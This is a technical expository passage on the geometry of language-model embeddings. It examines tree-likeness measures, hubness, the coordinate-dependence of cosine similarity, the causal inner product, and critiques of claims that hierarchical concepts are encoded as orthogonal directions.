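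Real distances almost never pass the four-point test exactly, so researchers measure how badly they fail. *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (2025) explains the usual measure, $\delta$, which is half the gap between the two largest sums. For a whole set of points, $\delta$ is the largest value over all sets of four, and checking them all takes a lot of computation for a large set. Eleven concepts have only 330 sets of four, but 50,000 words have about $2.6\times10^{17}$.

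In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to ten open-weight language models. For each prompt and layer they sampled 2,000 sets of four token vectors, computed $\delta$ from Euclidean distances, and divided it by the largest distance in the sample. They report that the last layers are more tree-like than the middle ones.

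The paper's numbers don't fit its formula, however. In flat space the formula gives at most 0.29, for a unit square, whose opposite corners are $\sqrt2$ apart. No metric can give more than 0.5, yet the paper reports medians of about 0.995 for the middle layers of one model. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the pattern across layers is hard to trust.

A low value can also mislead. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes text embeddings with an average value of about 0.3 as tree-like. Some researchers double $\delta$ before dividing, which raises the flat-space limit to 0.59, so depending on the convention, 0.3 is either as far from tree-like as a square or about half as far. For eleven random vectors with 300 coordinates each, a rough calculation gives about 0.02 for a typical set of four, and the worst set is unlikely to exceed 0.1. These values are low because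 the distances between random vectors are nearly equal, so the vectors form something close to a bush. A low value is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only if the model's vectors are more tree-like than random vectors with the same spread of distances.

### Tests that need only the order of the distances

Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, analyse people's judgments of which of two items is more like a third, without using numerical distances. They assume only that people more often choose the item closer to the third.

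Some sets of similarity judgements are incompatible with any symmetric distance, meaning one that is the same in both directions. Suppose people judge "robin" to be more similar to "gull" than to "owl", "gull" more similar to "owl" than to "robin", and "owl" more similar to "robin" than to "gull". The distance between "robin" and "gull" would then have to be both shorter and longer than the distance between "gull" and "owl", which is impossible.

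Other answers rule out a tree. Take "robin", "penguin", "squirrel" and "seal", and suppose that people notice both whether an animal is a bird and whether it lives at sea. Of the other three, they find "seal" the least like "robin". Among "penguin", "squirrel" and "seal", they find "penguin" and "squirrel" the least alike. Then, whatever the exact distances, the sum of the distances from "robin" to "seal" and from "penguin" to "squirrel" is larger than the sum for either other way of pairing the four, so no additive tree fits.

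Each person's answers contain some noise, so Victor and colleagues estimate the probability that the underlying preferences fit each structure. They compare the result with altered data in which they reverse randomly chosen answers. In one experiment, two people compared 24 photographs of faces, eight from each of three age groups. The answers for the full set didn't look like a strict hierarchy, but those within each age group came closer to one than unstructured answers would.

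The tree test misses moderate departures from a tree. In simulations, points lay along two lines that met at an angle. When the angle was 150°, the order of the flat distances was the same as in a tree, so no ordinal test could tell them apart. At 90° the test still missed the difference. It detected the difference clearly only at 30°, and only with enough reliable answers.

The order of the distances among names and members can, on its own, rule out a tree or a flat map with few dimensions, but it can never rule out a flat space with enough dimensions. Any number of points can be equally far apart in such a space, and very slight changes to the distances can put the pairs in any order while still letting the points fit in flat space.

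Ordinal tests do have an advantage for embeddings: the result is the same for cosine distance and for angle, since both rank pairs alike.

### Nearest neighbours and hubs

The centrality check that Tversky and colleagues proposed also needs only the order of the distances. It revealed a flaw in the two-dimensional maps of fruit, but it is of little use in an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, where the geometry easily allows "bird" to be the nearest neighbour of every bird in the vocabulary.

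High-dimensional spaces also produce such points without any categories. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the reason with random points whose coordinates each have a variance of 1. In three dimensions, some pairs are close and others far apart, but in 300 dimensions, no pair in the sample of 10,000 is closer than 20, and most are about 25 apart. Each coordinate adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so a typical distance in 300 dimensions is about $\sqrt{600}\approx24.5$.

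When nearly all distances are alike, a small difference decides which point is nearest. A typical point here has a squared length of 300. If one point has a squared length of 250, its squared distance from every other point is on average 50 less than usual. It will then be among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated points, which makes it a hub.

Averaging makes this much worse. The mean of ten random vectors in this space has a squared length of about 30. An unrelated random vector is about $\sqrt{330}\approx18.2$ from that mean but 24.5 from other vectors, so the mean of an invented category is the nearest neighbour of nearly everything. Measuring angles instead of distances removes this advantage, because the mean is still roughly at right angles to unrelated vectors.

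Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They called a point a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. In one comparison, they measured Euclidean distances in the output table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and found between 92 and 219 hubs in each model. Most of the leading hubs were junk, such as long runs of spaces and placeholders that ordinary text never contains. One token in Llama 3 was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others.

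Scaling the vectors to length 1, which gives the same neighbours as cosine similarity, left OLMo with 2 hubs but Llama 3 with 157, so cosine similarity doesn't reliably remove hubs.

High dimension can't be the whole explanation either. In three of the five models, some token vectors were very close together, unlike the random points, yet these models still had hubs. Nielsen and colleagues also examined Pythia at several stages of training. With vectors scaled to length 1, its output table had no hubs after 512 steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 at the end, although the number of dimensions never changed.

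Some hubs are harmless. When the models predict the next token, they often rank the same common words and punctuation marks among the ten most likely. On one collection of text, Pythia's top guess was right 39% of the time when it was such a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. But this result concerns closeness between a context and a possible next token, so it gives no reason to trust a list of a word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.

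### A procedure for "bird" and ten members

A researcher could test whether a language model places "bird" among its members as follows.

The test uses ten bird names, chosen before looking at any vectors. The list includes unusual birds, such as "penguin" and "ostrich", and leaves out names with a common second meaning, such as "crane". The controls need ten words from each of nine other categories, such as fish, tools and furniture, and these are chosen in the same way.

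The researcher writes about twenty sentence openings that suit all the words equally well, such as "She wrote a page about the". Most current language models read from left to right, so only the text before a word can affect its vector. The researcher then puts every word into every opening, takes the vector at the word's last token, scales it to length 1, averages over the openings, and scales the average to length 1 again. This gives each word one vector per layer, which is used in every comparison. The researcher either chooses the layer in advance or reports results for every layer.

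A category's members can evidently group together without gathering around the vector for its name. In *Joint Embeddings of Hierarchical Categories and Entities*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2016) used word2vec to sort 83 concepts into ten categories. Clustering the concepts gave a purity of 0.86, which means that 86% of them belonged to the majority category of their cluster. Assigning each concept to the nearest category name gave 0.74. Part of the gap may come from the clustering, since they reported the best result from several clustering methods.

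The test compares the average cosine between different members, $r$, with the average cosine between the name and a member, $q$. If $q>r$, the name is on average closer to the members than they are to each other. For ten members, the largest possible value of $q$ is $\sqrt{(1+9r)/10}$, and dividing $q$ by that maximum gives the cosine between the name and the members' mean.

If $r=0.40$ and $q=0.55$ (invented numbers), the maximum possible $q$ is 0.68, so "bird" has a cosine of $0.55/0.68=0.81$ with the mean of the birds. We can also count how many birds have "bird" as their nearest neighbour among the eleven words, and how many words from outside the category have it among their ten nearest in the vocabulary. If the second count is high, "bird" is a hub.

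To test for a tree, one can apply the four-point test to all 330 sets of four, using angles as distances, and count the sets in which the order of the angles alone rules out a tree. Ten birds from one category can look like a bush, with no clear subgroups, so the members should include subgroups such as songbirds and seabirds.

**Controls.** Each one removes a different explanation:

- *Shuffled labels.* Exchange the ten category names, leaving the groups of members intact. If "fish" is as close to the birds as "bird" is, the closeness has nothing to do with birds. To check whether the members belong together, shuffle them among the categories as well.
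- *Random vectors.* Replace the eleven vectors with random ones of the same dimension. These are easy to beat on $q$, which will be near 0. They matter more for the tree test, where they show how tree-like the vectors look from dimension alone.
- *An untrained network.* Run the same sentences through a network of the same design before any training. This catches closeness that comes from shared pieces of words, as with "bird" and "blackbird", or from the shared sentences.
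- *Words matched for frequency.* Replace "bird" with an equally common noun that doesn't name a category of animals, and replace the members with equally rare nouns. Word frequency can affect both the length and the direction of a vector.

The results then support different conclusions:

| Result | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| $q>r$, and no control comes close | At this layer and by this measure, "bird" is close to the middle of these birds |
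| $q>r$, but a matched common noun does as well | "Bird" may be a hub, or merely common |
| $q>r$, but the untrained network does as well | The words or sentences account for the result without any learning |
| $q<r$, but the members are closer together than shuffled ones | The birds form a group, and the word "bird" is off to one side of it |
| The vectors are more tree-like than random or shuffled ones | The distances have some hierarchy in them |
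| The order of the distances often rules out a tree | Birds group in ways that cross, for example by family and by habitat |
| Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance on the unscaled vectors disagree | Nothing yet, unless there is a reason to prefer one |

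## Whether a representation has one correct distance

The test for "bird" is inconclusive when cosine similarity and Euclidean distance disagree, unless there is a reason to prefer one of them. A model's coordinates are also partly arbitrary, so choosing between the two measures does not fully solve the problem.

Suppose a model represents each animal with two numbers. The first is 1 for birds and −1 for other animals, and the second is 1 for animals that fly and −1 for those that don't. "Robin" is then (1, 1), "penguin" is (1, −1) and "bat" is (−1, 1). "Robin" has a cosine similarity of 0 with both of the others.

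Doubling the first coordinate of every animal changes "robin" to (2, 1) and "penguin" to (2, −1), so their cosine is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Doubling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6.

| Coordinates | Cosine of robin and penguin | Cosine of robin and bat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| First one doubled | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second one doubled | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Doubling the first coordinate needn't change the model's outputs. If the next layer computes $3x_1+5x_2$, it gets 8 for "robin". After the doubling, a next layer that computes $1.5x_1+5x_2$ still gets 8, and its results for the other animals are also unchanged. A change of internal coordinates that the next layer undoes is called a reparametrisation. Three networks can therefore behave identically even though cosine similarity places "robin" closer to "penguin" in one, closer to "bat" in another, and equally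 close to both in the third.

The triangle inequality can't reveal this, because it holds in all three versions. In each, the angles from "robin" to "penguin" and from "robin" to "bat" add up to 180°, which is the angle between "penguin" and "bat".

Stretching the axes is a special case of a more general change. If the next layer multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, one can replace $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$, without changing the result. The dot product of two hidden states $u$ and $v$ then becomes $u^\top D^\top D\,v$. For example, suppose "bird" and ten kinds of bird are represented by eleven vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others, one can choose $D$ to give them any set of pairwise angles that eleven such vectors can have.

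Using only measures that no invertible matrix can change has a limit, shown by a result from Kornblith and colleagues that Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If there are at least as many coordinates as items, and no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others, such a measure can't distinguish two representations of those items.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this effect on trained networks. ("Gauge freedom" is the physicists' term for a choice of coordinates with no observable effect.) In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the hidden states by an invertible matrix and put its inverse into the final layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's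 ten nearest neighbours before and after, and divided the number of images in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.72, which means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and about 16% changed, not about 28% as Cain says.

In a second network, which classifies photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave about 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour. Cain chose these matrices, so the experiments show how much the cosines can vary without affecting predictions, but they don't measure how much the cosines differ between trained networks.

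### When training leaves the scaling free

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a common kind of model whose training doesn't determine how its embeddings are scaled. They studied recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The data are a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ each hold $k$ numbers per item. A film's embedding is its row of $B$, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of $A$ for the films they have watched. The model predicts a user's interest in a film by taking the dot product of their embeddings.

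Training minimises the error plus a penalty that discourages large numbers. Two penalties are common:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\,\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\left(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\right)$$

Objective 1 depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product. Doubling the first column of $A$ and halving the first column of $B$ leaves the product unchanged, so both versions fit the training objective equally well. Rescaling any of the $k$ columns in this way also preserves the product, but it can change the cosines between films. When $k$ equals the number of items, one of the equally good solutions gives every two different films a cosine of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result", because it makes each film similar only to itself. Other solutions with the same predictions give very different cosines.

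Objective 2 penalises the two factors separately, which fixes the scaling. Let $a$ be the sum of squares in one column of $XA$ and $b$ the sum of squares in the matching column of $B$. Multiplying the first column by $t$ and dividing the second by $t$ makes their contribution to the penalty $t^2a+b/t^2$, which is smallest only at $t^2=\sqrt{b/a}$. The solution is then unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

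A unique cosine may still measure similarity poorly, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this one works best. They also note that objective 1 gave better predictions on new data in earlier experiments. In their own simulation, with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model produced very different cosines.

Word2vec has the same freedom. Its classifier uses only the dot product $c\cdot w$, so one could multiply every target vector by $D$ and every context vector by the transposed inverse of $D$ without changing any probability. In practice, training settles on one scaling. Each step adds a multiple of $c$ to $w$ and the same multiple of $w$ to $c$. If the steps and the starting vectors are small, this keeps the target and context vectors spread out in nearly the same way. But this scaling comes from the training method, and another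 would predict words equally well.

### Training on vectors of length 1

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. Keeping every item's vector at length 1 during training rules out most stretches, because they would change the lengths. Contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, usually keeps vectors at this length, as in CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

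Bouhsine claims to prove that no stretch can keep every vector at length 1, but the proof overlooks that stretching one axis can make up for shrinking another. For example, suppose the unit vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have their first coordinate multiplied by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and their second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. Both squared lengths remain (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, but the cosine changes from 0 to (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

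The conclusion does hold with enough vectors. Each vector puts one condition on the $k$ stretching factors, so $k$ vectors in general position force all the factors to be 1. Ruling out every invertible matrix except rotations takes $k(k+1)/2$ vectors, or 45,150 for embeddings with 300 coordinates. A text encoder can embed far more texts than that, so the reply is largely right for encoders trained on unit vectors.

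The reply doesn't cover much else. Bouhsine concedes that the inner layers of deep networks remain a problem, and that rescaling vectors after training can't undo the distortion. PulseAugur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, lists the paper as withdrawn by its author and gives no reason. Where the reply applies, the cosine is the measure that training optimised. In a model trained to match pictures with captions, it reflects which captions go with which pictures, which may or may not follow the categories a researcher has in mind.

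### What a transformer allows

Most language models are transformers, in which each token's hidden state passes through the layers in the residual stream. Each component takes the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. In most current designs, the component first normalises its input, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates.

If a coordinate is stretched before RMSNorm, the next layer can't generally undo the change by shrinking that coordinate again. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged, because its root mean square is already 1. If the first coordinate is doubled, RMSNorm turns the resulting (2, 1) into about (1.26, 0.63). Halving the first coordinate then gives (0.63, 0.63), which is 0.63 times the original output. For (1, 0), the result is 0.5 times the original output, so no single rescaling in the next layer can correct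 both vectors.

*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm by any orthogonal matrix leaves the outputs unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match. *ARO* (2026) points out that the rotation must be the same in the input table, every layer and the output table. Rotations preserve all distances and angles, so a cosine measured in the residual stream is the same in all of these equivalent versions of the model.

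Normalisation also gives some reason to prefer cosine to Euclidean distance here. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a paper on extracting features from hidden states, observes that normalisation removes a vector's length before any component uses the vector. When the paper's feature detectors could learn any mixture of cosine similarity and vector length, none learned to use the plain dot product.

But the result depends on where in the network one measures. After dividing, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. *QuaRot* (2024) moves these gains into the next layer's weights without changing the network's outputs. The vector just after the gains can therefore be stretched in the same way as the toy animals.

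LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. If every component of a model receives the hidden states through LayerNorm, one can add 3 to every coordinate of every hidden state without changing the output. For two hidden states whose coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this can raise the cosine from 0 to 9/10. Subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates before computing cosines avoids this.

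The freedom is greatest inside the attention mechanism, which determines how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues show that these dot products stay the same if the queries are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the keys by its transposed inverse. The rotary position encodings in many current models reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Yao and colleagues also discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. The matrices can change those cosines, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs.

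At the output end, a token's score is the dot product of the last hidden state and that token's output vector. A matrix applied to the hidden states can again cancel against one applied to the output vectors, leaving the scores unchanged. *All or None* (2024) explains that if two models always give the same next-token probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, their final hidden states are the same up to an invertible linear map. Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with almost the same outputs but very dissimilar representations.

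Separately trained models don't have to differ as much as this freedom allows. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starting points. A dictionary of features learned from one copy was useless for reconstructing another's hidden states. After a rotation was fitted to the pair, the same dictionary accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance in those states. If the copies differed only by a rotation, all nine would have the same cosines. The copies don't match that closely, since even after the rotation the features' activity agreed only moderately, at 0.25 to 0.44. Still, this is the kind of evidence Yao and colleagues ask for. They accept that the distances in one trained network are facts about that network, but want to see them recur across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

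### Choosing a distance on purpose

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in 2024 to choose the inner product (a generalised dot product) by specifying a property it should have. They start from the output vectors, where a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, has a direction if going from "robin" to "robins", from "gull" to "gulls" and so on always moves the vector the same way. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change freely without the other, as grammatical number and language can. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the definition of a causal inner product as one that puts the directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

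To estimate it, Park and colleagues compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary and use

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\Sigma^{-1}\gamma' .$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe, which is to multiply every vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and take ordinary dot products. This is called whitening, and it makes the variance 1 in every direction. With "dog" added to the toy animals at (−1, −1), whitening exactly undoes the doubling, so "robin" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0 in all three versions. In general, if a matrix $A$ acts on the output vectors, $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the two $A$s cancel in the formula.

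The causal inner product removes the ambiguity, but only by adding assumptions. Its estimate assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when every token counts equally, including the runs of spaces and unused placeholders found among the hubs. Researchers must also decide which concepts are separable. For example, it is unclear whether being a bird and flying are separable, since most birds fly. Several findings on how models represent "is a kind of" rely on this inner product and therefore on these assumptions.

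The right angles are also weak evidence that the model keeps concepts separate. Yao and colleagues report an argument by Golechha and colleagues that high dimension and whitening can produce near-right angles on their own. Leaving "dog" out again shows how strong the effect of whitening can be. Any three points in a plane that aren't on one line end up equally far apart after their mean is subtracted and they are whitened. The same happens whenever the number of vectors exceeds the number of independent directions they vary in by at most one. The effect is milder for a vocabulary, which has many more tokens than coordinates. However, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which training itself makes separate concepts orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

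Cain suggests whitening hidden states too, as a standard choice of coordinates. In the digit network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening. After whitening, the direction with the smallest variance, about 1/2,400 of the largest, counts as much as any other. That may be an improvement if the model uses this direction for something subtle, but if the direction holds mostly noise, the nearest neighbours will reflect that noise. The variances also depend on which inputs the researcher collected.

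A third proposal is to measure distance by the effect on the output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compares two contexts by the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that the model gives to each possible next token. The Fisher–Rao distance between them is

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i} ,$$

which is twice the angle between the vectors of square roots. It is a metric, and a reparametrisation can't change it because the outputs stay the same. (Steck and colleagues make a similar suggestion for recommenders, which is to compare users by their rows of $XAB^\top$.)

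A small change $\delta h$ to a hidden state changes the output by approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The matrix $G$ acts as an inner product, but it varies between hidden states, so it gives a distance only between nearby points. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted change, with a median ratio of 1.000.

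Picozzi also asked whether ten separately trained models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, put the same pairs of contexts close together. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances. For distances between hidden states, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

The higher agreement makes output distance more reproducible, but not necessarily a better guide to concepts. All ten models learned to predict human text, so one would expect them to make similar predictions. "The robin" and "the postman" may both lead to "arrived", while two contexts about robins may lead to quite different words. The shared pattern of output distances had a correlation of at most 0.44 with a text encoder's distances, in a test where the next token answered a factual question. The correlation fell to 0.23 after Picozzi controlled for surface features of the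 text.

### Narrow cones, dominant dimensions and frequent words

Even when the coordinates are settled, cosines between trained vectors are often hard to interpret. In 2019 Ethayarajh reported that the contextual embeddings of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are anisotropic, meaning that they aren't spread evenly over all directions. In many models they lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have high cosines.

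The cause can be as simple as a component that all the vectors share. Take vectors of length 1 and add to each the same vector of length $c$, at right angles to all of them. A cosine of $s$ then becomes

$$\frac{c^2+s}{c^2+1} .$$

With $c=3$, the cosine between unrelated words rises from 0 to 0.90, and a cosine of 0.5 rises to 0.95. The pairs keep the same order here, but the order can change if some words have more of the shared component than others.

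Tacheny (2026), in *Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces*, reports that pretrained embeddings still show this pattern. Their cosines bunch together in a narrow high band whether or not the texts are related, but the order of the cosines agrees well with human judgements. A cosine of 0.9 therefore means little without knowing what unrelated texts score in the same model, and a fixed cut-off such as 0.7 may let everything through. Tacheny keeps the vectors unchanged and converts the cosines with a rising curve fitted to human ratings. The severity of the problem varies by encoder, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for whether cosine is reliable for a given one.

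A single coordinate can have the same effect. Suppose two unrelated hidden states each have 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 are 1 or −1 at random and the last is 100 in both. The dot product is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the last coordinate, and each squared length is 14,095, so the cosine is about 0.71.

The residual stream's design does not single out any coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some become outliers anyway, and cites work that attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts each coordinate separately. *QuaRot* removes such outliers by rotating the hidden states, which spreads the large value over many coordinates so that each number fits into four bits. The rotation does not remove the outlier's effect on similarity, because it leaves the cosine at 0.71.

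Whether the cosine of 0.71 affects what the model computes depends on the next layer. If the gain for the large coordinate is 0.01 and the other gains are 1, the next component receives that coordinate in proportion to 1 instead of 100, and the cosine between the two vectors it receives is close to 0. The cosine of 0.71 is accurate for the residual stream, but it is a poor measure of how similar the two words are in the component's input.

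Word frequency distorts cosines in the other direction. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements. In one regression on 2,710 pairs of uses with the same meaning, each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower, after controlling for the word's number of senses and other factors. At that rate, the cosine for a word a thousand times as common would be about 0.1 lower.

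BERT is from 2018, and the effect may be weaker or absent in current models. If it persists, it would affect the test for "bird", since "bird" is much more common than "penguin" or "ostrich". The cosines between "bird" and its members would be too low, so a category name that belongs in the middle of its members would seem to lie off to one side.

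## How "is a kind of" is encoded in vectors

Distance is symmetric, so the distance between "robin" and "bird" can't show which of the two is the category, even though correcting for word frequency might make it more accurate. Unusual closeness doesn't reliably identify a category and its member either, because "robin" may be as close to "sparrow" as it is to "bird".

An encoding of a one-way relation such as "is a kind of" must distinguish the narrower concept from the broader one. For example, the narrower concept's vector could contain the broader concept's vector as a component, or the broader concept could occupy a region that encloses the narrower one's.

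### A category as a component that its members share

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from how a language model computes next-token probabilities. The probability of token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(h\cdot g(y))$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $g(y)$ is the token's output vector, both in the coordinates of the causal inner product. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ therefore changes the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_0$ by $v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$.

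A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring "cat" over "dog". It must then have the same dot product with "cat", "dog" and every other animal word. By the same argument it must have a single, lower dot product with all the remaining words, and a shift of the origin makes that lower value 0. For a category $w$ with unit direction $u_w$, the requirement is

$$u_w\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases}b_w & \text{if } y \text{ belongs to } w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

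The category's vector is $\ell_w=b_w u_w$, the direction scaled to length $b_w$. Taken literally, this makes "penguin" exactly as much a bird as "robin". Park and colleagues expect a trained model to match this only approximately, with values scattered around $b_w$ and 0.

Category $z$ is a kind of $w$ if every word in $z$ is also in $w$. For such a pair, their main theorem puts the step from parent to child at right angles to the parent:

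$$\ell_w\cdot(\ell_z-\ell_w)=0 .$$

The vector from "animal" to "bird" changes the odds of birds relative to other animals. Adding the vector for "animal" must not change those odds, so the two vectors are at right angles under the causal inner product.

For example, let "animal" be (3, 0, 0) and "bird" be (3, 4, 0). Their dot product is 9, which equals the squared length of "animal" but is only 36% of the squared length of "bird". The "bird" vector contains all of "animal" and adds a component of its own, (0, 4, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6 whichever vector comes first, so it doesn't show which concept is a kind of the other.

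Sibling categories are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three siblings, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. The simplex for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" should lie at right angles to the vector for "animal".

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this on the output vectors of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and report largely similar results for Llama-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. To estimate a category's direction they used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the member words have a high average and little spread. With $\mu_w$ and $\Sigma_w$ as the mean and covariance of the members' vectors, the direction is $\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w$, rescaled to length 1. (In practice they used a regularised estimate of $\Sigma_w$, since there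 are more dimensions than words.)

They fitted each direction to 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. After dividing by $b_w$, they found values close to 1 for the held-out nouns and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out values fell to about 0. This is good evidence that a category's words share a component.

They also calculated what happens to the log-odds when one adds the contrast between two categories, scaled to length 1, to a hidden state:

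| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Contrast within one category | Change for that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The averages on the right are near 0, which fits the theory. But the theory requires 0 for every pair of words, and a change of 1.22 multiplies or divides the odds by more than three.

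The right-hand column is also weaker evidence than it looks. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, so the difference between two random tokens along any direction averages 0 and is typically about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ in size. The contrast between plants and animals separates mammals from reptiles no better than a random direction would.

### Emotions, nonsense and shuffled words

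Critics ran the published code on two other sets of words. One contained words for emotions, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. The other contained five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. Both sets produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal words. Joy and sadness also appeared to be at right angles, although one might expect them to be opposites.

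The simplices are easy to explain, because almost any 2,049 points form a simplex in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, just as any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle. Only the clustering of words around the corners could be evidence of how Gemma organises its concepts, and only if those words weren't used to place the corners.

According to the reply to the critics, their plot of joy and sadness left out the vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, so by this measure the two emotions are slightly alike.

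Park and colleagues compared the right angles with two baselines. In the first, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child moved far from 0. This would happen with any unrelated vectors, because subtracting one from the other leaves a result that points partly away from the one subtracted. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is −0.71. The baseline does show that high dimension alone can't produce the right angle, which requires the child to overlap with the parent by a specific amount.

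Set inclusion alone can supply that overlap. The second baseline shuffled the output vectors but kept the lists of words, and parents and steps were still at right angles. The reason is easiest to see with plain averages in place of the fitted directions. Let a category have $n$ words with random vectors, each of squared length $L$ and all at right angles to each other, and let a subcategory have $m$ of those words. Call the two averages $p$ and $c$. Then $\|p\|^2=L/n$. Each of the $m$ shared words adds $L/(nm)$ to $p\cdot c$, so $p\cdot c$ is also $L/n$, and $p\cdot(c-p)=0$.

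The same calculation gives a cosine of $\sqrt{m/n}$ between the category and the subcategory, or 0.71 if the subcategory has half the category's words. So a category's vector lies near its subcategories' vectors even when the word vectors are random. Park and colleagues saw this when they compared cosines with WordNet. After shuffling, parents and children were still similar, but siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" were not.

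They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child category's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real vectors kept their right angles, but the shuffled ones now gave cosines of around −0.2. Plain averages of random vectors give similar values, −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 if it has a fifth. Two samples of birds have nearly the same average, unlike two samples from a nonsense category.

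The remaining result is mostly what the held-out words had already shown, that members of a real category share a component. The right angle also means that bird words have, on average, as much of the "animal" component as animal words in general. This is also partly automatic, because if a parent is the weighted average of its children, any child with more of the component than average must be offset by another with less. The empirical finding is that the individual deviations are small.

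The method also applies only to the output table and to concepts that are single tokens, so it can't handle a pair like Babe Ruth and "baseball player". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives this example and proposes a method for studying hierarchies in the intermediate layers.

### Right angles from word counts

Nava and Wyart trace the geometry to how often words occur together, so that it needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies. They start from a table with the entries

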